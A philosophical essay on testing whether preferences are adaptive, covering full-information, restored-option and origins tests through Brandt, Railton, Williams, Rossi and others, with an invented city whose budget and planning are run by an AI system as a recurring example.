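In the invented city, x is the AI system that runs the budget and planning, and y is an elected council with the power to do so. Asking the 800 contented residents about a council that might come back could provoke reactance, and telling them that it has gone for good could encourage them to make the best of it. To run the restore-now version properly, the tester would need to make a genuine offer, such as a binding vote, to the whole city, because a council cannot return for only some residents. If 700 of the 800 still choose the system, some will approve of it on its merits, some will doubt that a new council would have real power, and some will be in the stonemason's position. For the never-lost version, she could ask residents of a similar city that kept its council whether they would hand its work to the same system. If 30% would, against 80% here, then living under the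 system has probably produced much of its support, though part of the difference may come from what residents have learned about how well it works. She should look separately at residents under twenty-eight, who have never voted for a council in the city and may have taken their opinion of it from their parents. She can also ask the contented residents what they want that the system refuses them, because those who can name several things are less likely to have fitted their wants to what it provides. If the council does return, she should not judge it by its popularity in the first year.

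## The full-information test: would the preference persist if the person knew all the relevant facts?

A person may turn down a restored option because she does not know what it is like. A farm labourer who has never left the countryside may be wrong about the city, and offering him a room there would not correct such a mistake. The full-information test changes what a person knows but not her options. If she prefers x to y now but would switch to y if she vividly knew the facts about both, her preference for x depended on ignorance or error.

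The test works for Elster's fox, who rejects the grapes because he thinks they are green. If someone throws him a ripe one, he learns his mistake and loses his reason for scorning the grapes, even though the rest stay out of reach. The test works less well for a fox who knows that the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them. His preference doesn't depend on a factual error, so it passes the test. Jayamma, the underpaid brick carrier, raises the same problem if Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, is right about her. Jayamma knew how the kiln treated women. If she had stopped seeing this as wrong, telling her the wage rates again would not change what she wanted.

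### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt developed a detailed version of the test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy" and used it to define rational desires.

The procedure deals with intrinsic desires, or desires for things for their own sake. The loss of other desires is easy to explain. A man who wants a pill only because he thinks it will cure his cold will stop wanting it when he learns that it won't. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, describes Brandt's way of isolating an intrinsic desire, in which the person sets aside whatever would follow from getting the thing and checks whether she still wants it.

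She then collects the relevant facts. According to Velleman (1988) in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, she may use the science of her day, factual claims that rest on publicly accessible evidence, and logic. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect this desire in particular, so news that dampened all her desires by lowering her spirits would not count.

Next she brings these facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt asks for repetition because hearing a fact once rarely changes a long-standing habit. A smoker might have to picture damaged lungs many times while reaching for a cigarette. During this process, Brandt rules out the influence of prestigious people, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values.

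Finally, she sees which desires remain. Desires that survive the process or result from it count as rational, and those that cannot survive it count as irrational.

Nussbaum describes four kinds of mistaken desire that Brandt expected the procedure to remove. Some depend on false beliefs, and some on generalising from untypical examples. Others come from a culture that teaches people to shun things they have never tried, such as collecting garbage or marrying someone of another religion. The fourth kind are desires exaggerated by early deprivation. Brandt's example is a man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and became rich, but went on buying second-hand clothes and eating stale bread, to his family's distress. His thrift is an entrenched preference. Brandt thought such a desire would weaken once the person saw its causes, so his procedure uses some of the same information as the origins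 test.

But if the man studied his bank balance every morning for a year and still preferred stale bread, Brandt would have to call the preference rational. He accepted that some desires learned early in life might resist any amount of information, and he counted them as rational because he defined a rational desire as one that is not irrational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would pass the test, as would an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his job and family. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper traces the problem to Brandt's definition of relevance. If a drinker reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and is unmoved, the article is by definition irrelevant to his desire, so nobody can accuse him of ignoring relevant facts.

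A tester can avoid part of this problem by adopting a classification that Sennett suggests. Under it, a desire is irrational if information weakens it, rational if information creates or strengthens it, and neither if information leaves it unchanged. The tester would then record the rich man's thrift as "no result" and look for other evidence.

### Railton's informed adviser

In the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the test, from *Moral Realism* (1986), the informed person gives advice. Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. This idealized person, A+, then says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position.

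Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows about the dehydration, how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, and how much better they would make him feel. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did.

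Railton's test uses A+'s advice to A because the two have different needs. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more for himself, but he might well want A to seek some. A+ can also advise against a desire that would persist if A knew all the facts. Lonnie might still crave milk after learning everything about dehydration, and Lonnie-Plus could still want him to lose the craving. Similarly, the alcoholic's informed self might crave alcohol and still want him to stop wanting it.

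Railton offers this as an account of what is good for a person. To use it as a test of preferences, the tester asks whether A+ would want A to keep the preference. The answer depends on A's present situation. The informed self of the fifty-year-old stonemason might know exactly how satisfying a career in law would have been and still want the mason to keep preferring masonry, because retraining would now take too long. The restore-now version of the restored-options test gives the same result for the mason.

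Railton's version does not solve the problem of people who know the facts but have stopped caring, because A+ starts out with A's own concerns. If Jayamma really no longer minded the unequal pay, Jayamma-Plus might not mind it either, and would then advise her to carry on. Information can undo an adapted preference only if it bears on something the person still cares about. Jayamma was supporting her children from her earnings, so facts about what higher pay would buy for them might have moved her even though facts about fairness did not.

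### What the test assumes

A tester who relies on either version makes four assumptions:

1. The tester can present the facts in a way that does not itself decide what the person ends up wanting.
2. When the facts change what she wants, the change is an improvement.
3. One person can grasp very different lives well enough to compare them.
4. What she would want if she knew everything has some authority over her as she is now.

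Philosophers have attacked all four.

### The same facts presented differently

Velleman argues that people can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on their desires. For example, a patient might be deciding whether to have an operation that ninety in a hundred people survive. Her doctor could show her a film of patients going home, or a film of the operation itself. Both films could be accurate and vivid, yet she might want the operation after seeing one and refuse it after seeing the other. Brandt does not specify which film to show, so there may be no single answer to what she would want if she vividly knew the facts.

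Railton acknowledges a similar difficulty. He observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, and he hopes that a complete set of beliefs would largely settle what a person wants. But he admits that this depends on big assumptions. One is that the order in which the person learns things makes no difference in the end. Another is that the description of the fully informed person fixes all of that person's beliefs, at least once someone has chosen a language to state them in.

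The best reply is to vary the presentation and see whether the answer changes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, compares informed desires with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenter has the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is about equally hungry each time and changes the order. The doctor could likewise show the patient both films in different orders on different days. If she wants the operation every time, her preference does not depend on the presentation. If her answer keeps changing, the tester should report that she has no settled informed preference, and for some people and some choices that will be correct. This reply is limited because nobody can try every possible presentation.

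### When information changes a preference for the worse

Loeb (1995) argues that information can change a desire without improving it. Suppose a woman is about to fly to her sister's wedding, reads true, detailed accounts of plane crashes and no longer wants to go. She already knew that flying carried a tiny risk, and that risk hasn't changed. The accounts changed her desire by frightening her, and it is hard to see why her new desire should count for more than the old one. Sennett makes a related complaint about Brandt's procedure, which records how a person responds to the facts but does not assess whether her response is the right one.

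The philosopher David Enoch, as Sobel summarises him, raises a more general doubt. People improve an instrument when they want it to track something independent of it. A man puts a new battery in his watch, for example, because he wants it to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. But some philosophers hold that a thing is good for a person because she would desire it if she were informed. On that view, her desires have nothing independent to track, so Enoch asks why anyone should improve them with information.

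Sobel answers that information helps the person understand more accurately what an option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, but that is little evidence of whether she would benefit from eating some, because she is not responding to pineapple as it is. By the same reasoning, the tester can disregard the effect of the crash reports on the frightened traveller, since she learned nothing from them about what her flight would probably be like. A tester looking for deformed preferences can also give Enoch a simpler reply than Sobel's. She can treat informed preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, whatever makes it good, and improve that evidence for the same reason the man changes his battery.

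The tester still has to decide which responses come from better understanding, and Nussbaum doubts that anyone can do this without relying on values. Brandt wanted a procedure free of value judgments. He thought it would remove a disdain for garbage collecting, since a child uninfluenced by any culture would not feel it. Nussbaum replies that such a child might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice, which Brandt did not want to remove. She finds the same problem in the case of the rich man with the stale bread, because calling his desire to save "exaggerated" requires some idea of how much saving is reasonable. She thinks the procedure gives the results Brandt wants only because he has built his own liberal values into it. A tester can reduce this problem by stating the values she uses, though people who reject those values will then have grounds to reject her results.

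### Comparing very different lives

Full information about a way of life includes how it feels to the person living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes full-information accounts unworkable, because no single viewpoint could take in very different lives and rank them.

The test runs into difficulty because how a life feels depends partly on what the person has not experienced. A villager may love the yearly fair because she has never seen anything grander. An informed self who remembers a hundred great festivals will not feel what she feels. The informed self could try living each life in turn and forgetting it before starting the next, so that she experienced each without memories of the others. But she would have to recover all the memories to compare the lives, which would bring back the original problem. If she instead judged each life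 while living it, her judgments might conflict, and she would have no neutral standpoint from which to settle the conflict. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's view that the limits full information removes do much to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises a similar ideal, a "birds-eye point of view" that would include the points of view of all the people one might become. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike a choice between licorice and peach ice cream, this choice can change the person's tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

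This objection is a particular problem for a test of adaptive preferences, because the villager's narrow experience is both the reason to doubt her contentment and part of what she enjoys. A tester who broadens her experience may destroy a real good and then conclude that it never existed.

Norlin points out that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine the fully informed adviser but does not prove that there could not be one. He also suggests limiting "full" information to what the person herself is capable of knowing, which would avoid the objection. But narrow circumstances can reduce what a person can learn or imagine, so a tester who respects this limit will miss some deformed preferences. Another reply is that many practical questions do not require comparing whole lives. A woman can learn that her well is contaminated and compare it with a clean one without becoming someone else. The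 tester can still use the test for questions like this while leaving the hardest comparisons unsettled.

### The authority of the informed self

Rosati argues that even if the fully informed self exists and has a clear opinion, the actual person may have no reason to care about it. What is good for someone must connect with what she cares about, and full information might change her so much that her informed self cares about different things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, her informed self must have empathy. If the woman herself has none, her informed self's wishes may not matter to her, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

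Railton can answer the chocolate case, because A+ gives advice for someone with A's tastes and would not recommend pie to a person who hates it. The case of the tactless woman is harder, since she may reject the concern on which the advice depends. According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati herself allows that an informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, if it addresses the concerns that made someone want a better-informed view. Beaulieu (1997) adds that a person is already motivated partly by the kind of person she hopes to become. The tactless woman therefore has a reason to listen if she would like to be a good friend, but Rosati's objection stands if she would not.

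An actual test avoids some of this difficulty. When a tester informs a real person and asks her again, she is the one who has to live with her new answer, and she can say whether she endorses the change. But Railton warns that informing people may disturb what the tester is trying to measure, as merely asking them to reflect can. He thinks that anyone who attributes interests to people needs an account of these disturbances. A tester therefore needs at least a comparison group that answers the same questions without receiving the information.

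### Shemmer's narrower reading

Shemmer thinks that Railton's proposal needs a rule about what A+ may reasonably want for A, and considers several ways of reading the proposal. On the simplest reading, A+ wants A to have a different desire right now. But A's plans and information have not changed, so A could not understand why his desire had changed, and it would be odd for an adviser to want that. On another reading, A+ imagines that A already has all the information, but this makes A identical to A+ and removes the difference between what is good for each of them. On a third, A+ wants A to change his desire after hearing that A+ wants him to. This makes the change less mysterious but leaves open what A+ may reasonably ask for.

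Shemmer therefore adds a restriction. A+ may want A to adopt a desire only if it would be rational for A to adopt it on learning of the advice, meaning that A+ could justify the advice to A or to someone A has good reason to trust. Advice not to drink meets this condition when a man is about to drink petrol that he takes for gin, because evidence could convince him of what is in the glass and he already wants to stay alive. Advice to want vanilla ice cream does not meet it when the person has only ever eaten chocolate. Her informed self prefers vanilla because of the experience of tasting it, and nothing she now wants makes that experience a reason for her to change. On this reading, advice must rest on facts that others could check, together with the person's existing goals or goals she has good reason to adopt.

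Shemmer concludes that this reading is coherent but conflicts with ordinary judgments about what is good for people. In his example, a man in the mood for an action film goes to one and has a terrible time, though he would have loved a drama. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him. But his informed self could not have justified recommending the drama beforehand, because the film he chose was a perfectly good action film.

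The narrower reading makes a test of adaptive preferences much less likely to reject a preference wrongly, but more likely to miss an adaptive one. It protects people from testers who claim, on grounds nobody can check, to know what those people would want if they were better informed. But a person who has adapted thoroughly may have no remaining goal that would give her a reason to want the lost option, and her preference will then pass the test. The test can still identify the fox's preference as adaptive, because he is hungry and can be shown a ripe grape.

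To apply the test, an outsider also has to find out what A+ wants. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes a traveller named David who is miserable in a foreign country and does not know that there is a music festival nearby. An observer can guess that David would want to go if he is already a fan, but has little to go on if he has never listened to music, since some people love it on first hearing and others don't. Zhuang uses the example against Railton's attempt to ground values in natural facts, but it also applies to testers. They cannot consult David's informed self, so they have to look at better-informed people like him, or inform him and see what he then wants.

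### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

To estimate what people would prefer if they were better informed, political scientists compare people who share personal traits but differ in how much they know. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used this method to estimate how Americans would have voted in presidential elections if they had all been well informed. Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998).

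The researcher starts with a survey that records each respondent's opinion, traits such as income, sex, education and religion, and some measure of political knowledge. Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how well informed the respondents were, and Althaus used their answers to factual questions. The researcher then fits an equation of this form:

Yᵢ = a + bKᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼXᵢⱼ + Σⱼ dⱼ(Kᵢ × Xᵢⱼ) + eᵢ

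Here Yᵢ is person i's opinion, Kᵢ is her knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, Xᵢⱼ is her value for trait j, and eᵢ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficients cⱼ show how each trait is related to opinion among people who know nothing. The coefficients dⱼ belong to the interactions between knowledge and traits, and they allow knowledge to go with different opinions in different groups. To estimate a person's informed opinion, the researcher keeps her traits as they are and sets her knowledge to its maximum of 1:

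informed Yᵢ = a + b + Σⱼ (cⱼ + dⱼ)Xᵢⱼ

Averaging these predictions over everyone in the survey gives the estimated informed opinion of the public. (For a yes-or-no choice such as a vote, researchers usually adapt the equation so that each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1.)

Suppose a town of 500 homeowners and 500 tenants is considering a plan to replace its property tax with a sales tax. Let X be 1 for tenants and 0 for homeowners, and suppose that the survey yields this equation for the probability that someone supports the plan:

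Y = 0.5 + 0.2K + 0.2X − 0.6(K × X)

| | Support at K = 0 | Support at K = 0.5 | Support at K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Tenants | 70% | 50% | 30% |

If everyone in the town scores 0.5 on the knowledge scale, 300 homeowners and 250 tenants support the plan, a majority of 55%. If everyone scores 1, 350 homeowners and 150 tenants support it, and the plan loses its majority. Support rises by 10 percentage points among homeowners and falls by 20 among tenants, but total support falls by only 5 because the two changes partly cancel out.

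Bartels found a similar pattern in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's estimated probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter were fully informed. The differences were smaller in the electorate as a whole, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Errors that cancel out in an election result still matter for the full-information test, because it is meant to establish whether particular people's preferences would change.

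The method assumes that other tenants would think as well-informed tenants do if they learned more. This may be false, because people who follow politics can differ from their neighbours in ways the survey does not record, such as being more ambitious or having friends who are landlords. People may also learn about a subject because they already have an opinion on it. Adding more traits to the equation helps only with differences that researchers can measure.

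It also assumes that the knowledge scale measures the relevant knowledge. A respondent can know which party controls the legislature but not who would pay a sales tax, so a high score on general political questions falls far short of Brandt's vivid acquaintance with all the relevant facts. If hardly any tenants score near the top of the scale, the estimate for informed tenants depends more on the form of the equation than on tenants' answers.

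The method is also limited as a test for adaptation because it can only compare people with others in the survey. If a whole population has lived under the same limits, its best-informed members have probably adapted too, and may know a lot about their own arrangement and nothing about any other. Setting knowledge to its maximum would then make everyone's opinion resemble that of the best-informed adapted person. If informed opinion matches actual opinion, that is therefore weak evidence against adaptation unless some of the people surveyed know the alternatives well.

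### Giving people the information

An experiment doesn't need to assume that informed and uninformed people are otherwise alike, because the researcher chooses at random who gets the information. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, reports such an experiment with university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some students free access to an uncensored internet and tracked what they read, knew and believed over eighteen months.

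Access alone had little effect. Many of the students never used it, and those who did mostly ignored the blocked foreign news sites. For a limited period, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students with access to visit these sites by offering rewards in quizzes about the news. These students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, beliefs, political attitudes and stated intentions changed, and the changes lasted.

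Free access restored an option that the students had lacked, but most of them did not take it up. It would have been premature for someone running the restore-now version of the restored-options test to conclude that they were content with censored news, since the encouraged students' demand for uncensored news grew once they had some experience of it. The students without encouragement may have underestimated what they were missing, as one would expect of people who had never had it. To run the full-information test, a tester therefore has to get people to take information in, not merely make it available, as Brandt's insistence on vividness and repetition implies.

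The experiment does not show that the new attitudes were better founded than the old ones. Foreign news outlets have their own slant, and selective information can change people's minds just as balanced information can. The students who kept reading may also have acquired a taste for foreign news, as Elster's labourer may simply get used to the city. But because the students were assigned at random, the experiment gives strong evidence that the encouragement caused the changes. A survey comparing well-informed students with poorly informed ones could not have done so.

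### Andhra Pradesh before and after

The women of Andhra Pradesh who began demanding clean water after a government consciousness-raising programme also learned about their own health and living conditions. They were severely malnourished when Nussbaum talked with them, but before the programme they had known no other way of living, and had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards, besides protesting, they protected their food from flies and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." She adds that they were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

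Part of this fits the full-information test very well. The women did not know a fact about their own bodies, that they were malnourished. Nussbaum quotes the economist Christopher Bliss, who generally defends people's own judgments of how well they live but makes an exception for this kind of case, because people in a poor country may not realise how unhealthy they are. Nussbaum compares correcting such a mistake to giving someone eyeglasses. On this reading, the women were ignorant and may not have adapted at all, and telling them the facts let them apply a concern for their health that they already had.

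But the programme did more than supply facts. Nussbaum says that it took a normative approach, based on an idea of how people should be able to live. It may also have shown the women that officials were now willing to listen. If the women had wanted clean water all along, as Baber supposes, this would have given them a reason to complain. Nussbaum met them after the programme, so she had to reconstruct their earlier attitudes. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to interview women in several villages beforehand, then give some villages only the medical facts and others the full programme.

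It might be difficult to separate information from encouragement. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a member of an Indian organisation of self-employed women, who made videos of poor women doing things their viewers had thought impossible, such as working in health care. The viewers learned that women like them could do this work, and they also gained confidence. Nussbaum observes that nobody would call it progress if videos had taught the same women to stay indoors all day, and she concludes that people who praise the change must be relying on a view about what is good. Still, a video that shows a real vegetable seller making films gives accurate evidence of what vegetable sellers can do. A video that presented women as fit only for staying at home would give them a false belief, so the full-information test gives a reason to object to it without first settling what a good life is.

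### The city

In the invented city, the tester could use the survey method to ask whether the best-informed of the 1,000 residents support the AI system as much as the others do. But every resident has lived under the system for ten years, and nobody knows what an elected council would have done with the same budgets, so well-informed residents are a poor guide to what people would think if they knew both arrangements. She would learn more from an experiment. She could divide the 800 contented residents at random into two groups of 400 and, for several months, pay one group to learn about the system's decisions and mistakes, the record of the old council and of councils in similar cities, and the fact that residents can no longer change the system's goals. Supporters and critics of the system should both check the material for selective reporting, and some residents should get it in a different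 order. If 380 of the uninformed group still prefer the system at the end but only 260 of the informed group do, then roughly 30% of the contented residents preferred it only because they lacked this information. The tester would still need to investigate the 260, because some of them have compared the two arrangements and approve of the system, while others know that they have lost control of their city and have stopped minding. She can't distinguish the two by giving them more facts about budgets.

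## The origins test: would the preference persist once the person saw how it was formed?

In the origins test, the tester tells a person how she came to have a preference, rather than more about her options, and checks whether she keeps it. Suppose a woman has avoided singing since she was nine, when a teacher told her she was tone-deaf. She now learns that the choir had too few places and that the teacher told a third of the class the same thing. Her voice may still be poor, but she has lost her reason for not singing and may decide to try. Brandt expected the rich man who ate stale bread to change in a similar way.

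All preferences have causes, and most of those causes are harmless. The tester therefore needs to know which origins count against a preference.

### Influences that work only while they are hidden

Colburn thinks adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. People do not decide for themselves when a covert influence explains what they want. An influence is covert if it could explain the preference only if it were hidden from the person who has it.

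An influence can go unnoticed without being covert. A man may have forgotten that he took up the harp after hearing a cousin play. If his sister reminds him, the cousin's playing still explains why he started, so the influence was not covert.

Colburn supports this definition by comparing a person's own explanation of what he wants with an outsider's. The two usually overlap. A friend would say the man practises the harp because he thinks playing well is worthwhile, and the man would say the same. But if a cult brainwashes a woman into joining, an outsider's explanation will leave out her story of seeing the light, because that isn't why she joined. The true explanation doesn't include her own view of what is valuable, so it is hard to say that she decided for herself.

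The fox says he dislikes the grapes because they are sour. An observer says he dislikes them because he cannot reach them, an explanation hidden from the fox. If the fox learned that he thought the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he would have no reason to think them sour, and his contempt could not continue as before.

Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is. A Stoic who sets out to stop wanting grapes because he cannot have them knows why his wants are changing, and knowing this does not stop the change. Colburn allows that an open plan may use a covert technique. Someone who fails to change her own wants might ask an expert to change them by methods she will not notice. This still counts as character planning, because she made the decision openly.

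The word "always" depends on Colburn's definition of adaptation as unconscious. On Terlazzo's wider definition, the stonemason's preference for masonry is adaptive too, but the mason may know that law was closed to people from poor families, that masonry was the work available, and that a love of stone developed over the years. Acknowledging this does not weaken the preference, so the influence was not covert. Colburn's test will therefore flag the fox's preference but not the mason's.

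### The ice-cream advertisement

The philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), argues that persuasive advertising overrides people's autonomy by manipulating them without their knowledge and for no good reason. Colburn borrows an example from Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. According to *Reading Questions #7*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, the example has turned out to be false, so it is best to treat it as a thought experiment.

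The people in the queue would say they want ice cream because it is delicious. The influence of the hidden frames is covert, since these people do not think the frames are why they want it, and if they did, they could not go on wanting it for that reason alone.

Crisp's other example is closer to ordinary advertising. Advertisements for a cosmetics brand called Pongo Peach link it with an unconscious desire for adventure, and a customer who buys it says she wants to look good. If the advertisement openly told people with a sense of adventure to use Pongo Peach, the suggestion would look ridiculous and fail. A tester could therefore check for covert influence by making the same appeal openly to people who have not met it before and seeing whether it still works.

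Disclosure has a less certain effect on people who already have the desire. Crisp points out that the desire may persist after they learn about the frames. Some people in the queue will find other reasons to want ice cream, such as the heat or liking raspberry. Others will reject the desire but still feel it as a craving they would rather not have. In both cases, the frames alone no longer explain a preference that the person sincerely holds.

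The origins test has a serious problem. A preference that persists after disclosure may rest on reasons the person found only afterwards, so its persistence does not show that the original preference was sound. Asking for her reasons before disclosure would not help, because people under a covert influence can already offer good reasons, as everyone in the queue would have done by praising the ice cream.

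A comparison group would help. Suppose that 200 people see the film with the hidden frames and 200 similar people see it without them. In the interval, 120 of those who saw the frames want ice cream, compared with 60 of the others. The manager then tells the 120 about the frames, and 100 of them still want ice cream. The comparison suggests that only about 60 of the 120 would have wanted ice cream anyway, so at least 40 of the 100 are keeping a desire that the frames gave them, and they now have reasons of their own for it. Without the comparison, the manager might look at the 100 and conclude that the frames had done little.

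Those 40 may be right to keep the preference. Ice cream is pleasant, and someone who still wants it after thinking it over has as good a claim to it as anyone else. But their later reasons cannot justify what the cinema did, because the cinema did not rely on them.

### Christman's condition

The philosopher John Christman judges a preference by how the person responds to its history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. In later work he requires that she would not feel alienated from the desire if she reviewed how it arose. Someone alienated in this sense judges the desire to be mistaken and also feels it as a constraint she wants to be rid of.

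Christman and Colburn would disagree about some cases. A cinemagoer who laughs on hearing about the frames and buys the ice cream anyway is not alienated from her desire, so it meets Christman's condition even though it began with a covert influence. Another woman's parents openly pushed her to play the violin, rewarding her for practising and punishing her for stopping. She always knew why she played, so the influence was not covert, but if she looks back at thirty and feels that the ambition was never hers, it fails Christman's condition.

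A tester can check Christman's condition fairly directly by telling a person how her preference was formed and asking how she feels about it. But a person who has adapted thoroughly may feel no alienation, because her sense of what is acceptable has adapted too. Christman anticipates part of this problem by requiring that nothing, including the process that produced the desire, impair the person's reflection. A tester who enforces this requirement, though, can no longer rely on what the person says. She has to judge whether the person is calm because of her upbringing, which is the kind of judgment the condition seemed to make unnecessary.

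### When power produces its own acceptance

Hidden influences matter most when the person who benefits from a preference also had the power to shape it. Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, developed a principle for this situation as part of a theory of legitimate government. He begins by distinguishing ruling people from merely overpowering them. The Spartans openly treated the Helots, the population they had enslaved, as enemies, and in one period Spartan officials formally declared war on them each time they took office. A state that claims authority over people claims to do more than overpower them, so Williams thinks it owes each of them a justification that goes beyond the fact that it has power.

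A state can drill people into accepting a justification for its coercive power. Under Williams's critical theory principle, their acceptance does not count if the power being justified produced it. He had already put the idea as a question in an earlier book: would people give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it?

Suppose that the priests who govern an island teach that government by priests is just, and the islanders believe them. An islander who examines her belief might reason in four steps:

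1. She believes that the priests' rule is just only because the priests taught her so.
2. She trusts the priests on this subject because of their office.
3. Their office gives them authority on it only if their rule is just, so she has been relying on the belief to support itself.
4. The priests benefit from the belief and would probably have taught it whether or not it was true.

Their teaching now gives her no reason to think that their rule is just, and the islanders' agreement can no longer count in its favour. She has not shown that their rule is unjust, and she may find other arguments for it.

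Lukes's counterfactual removes the priests' power, whereas Williams's test leaves them in charge and changes only what the islanders understand about how their preferences were formed. This saves the tester from having to imagine an island without priests, but she must decide what counts as proper understanding. If the islanders judge that history only by what the priests taught them, they may conclude that the priests were wise to teach it.

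Williams calls the principle sound but admits it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief in the relevant sense. A government influences almost everything its citizens believe about it, if only by building the schools where they learn to read.

### Aytac's objection

In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Ugur Aytac (2021) argues that the critical theory principle fits badly with the rest of Williams's theory. As a political realist, Williams wants to derive standards for politics from politics itself, not from prior moral principles. His basic standard is the difference between political rule and domination, and he uses the principle to find subtler forms of domination. Aytac replies that the principle is a standard for beliefs. It identifies people who reason in a circle, as the islanders do when they trust the priests because of what the priests have taught them, but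 people can also do this about a ruler who does not dominate them.

In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of belonging with the ruler, and they accept the ruler's justification only because of this bond. Aytac draws on social psychology research suggesting that even trivial groupings lead people to favour their own side. The ruler's power produced the insiders' acceptance, so that acceptance fails Williams's principle. But the ruler coerced the outsiders, not the insiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who walks home more carelessly at night after the police arrest a violent man nearby. The arrest affects the citizen's beliefs, but the police have not coerced the citizen.

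Even if the ruler has deprived the insiders of the valuable ability to judge without bias, Aytac thinks this would be domination only if the ruler kept an advantage over them, and the ruler may be just as biased as they are. Manipulation is different, because a manipulator knows what the victim does not.

Aytac therefore adds a condition to the principle. Acceptance should be discounted only if the power alone produced it and the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. For example, a state that censors newspapers coerces the editors, but it also gains control over what readers can know and can use that to steer them, so Aytac counts the readers as indirectly coerced.

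His argument succeeds against Williams's use of the principle to detect domination, but it gives a tester no reason to adopt the narrower version. A tester wants to know whether people's approval of an arrangement is evidence that it deserves approval. The insiders approve of the ruler out of a loyalty they would feel however badly the ruler governed, so their approval is weak evidence whether or not anyone dominates them. The original principle suits the tester's purpose better because it is a standard for beliefs.

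### Rossi's filter

In *Critical Responsiveness* (2024), the political theorist Enzo Rossi explicitly treats the principle as a standard for beliefs and combines it with survey research. Many social scientists follow the sociologist Max Weber and measure a government's legitimacy by whether people believe it is legitimate, or by how closely its actions match their values. Rossi objects that rulers can achieve a close match by teaching people the rulers' values. He proposes to filter people's preferences by investigating how they came to believe the government is legitimate, and to give weight only to support that does not depend on a badly distorted belief.

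Rossi explains the filter with an analogy. The author of a scholarly article may be its best critic, but a journal editor who knowingly relied on the author's own review would be reckless, because self-review is not a reliable way to find faults. Powerful people who supply the beliefs that justify their power are in the same position as that author. Rossi objects only that the method is unreliable, so he does not have to show that they are lying or that their power is unjust.

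Researchers can apply the filter by tracing where a justification came from and how it reached the people who believe it. They can also compare it with the facts, since if a story survives despite strong evidence against it, someone is probably helping to maintain it. Rossi gives the example of the official stories about ethnic origins that supported apartheid in South Africa, which historical and ethnographic evidence easily refutes.

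Critics of Williams doubt that anyone can discount such support without bringing in moral assumptions. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall 2015) defends his theory of legitimacy against the charge that it tacitly relies on moral claims. Rossi thinks the critical theory principle does rely on a moral ideal, that of not being in another's power, and tries to do without that ideal. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene agree with Weber that a government can be legitimate even if it generates its own support. Rossi replies that people must understand their society well enough to tell whether they live under a genuine political order or a disguised form of domination, and that power that generates its own support distorts their understanding. One could agree with Cozzaglio and Greene about legitimacy and still accept that support based on distorted understanding is poor evidence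 of how well a government serves people.

Rossi's harder problem is where to set the filter. He acknowledges that every society passes on beliefs through its existing institutions, often harmlessly, so he is most suspicious of beliefs that come from groups with far more power than others. He leaves open how unreliable a source must be before its influence disqualifies a belief, and he accepts that his approach may call many familiar institutions into question, from states to families. A strict threshold would produce many false alarms.

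### A good government that teaches civics

A decent government that runs schools will teach children how its courts and parliament work and why they deserve respect. The children have to attend, and the government chooses the syllabus. If the children grow up to approve of the government, its power has helped to produce their approval. A strict reading of Williams's principle would discount that approval.

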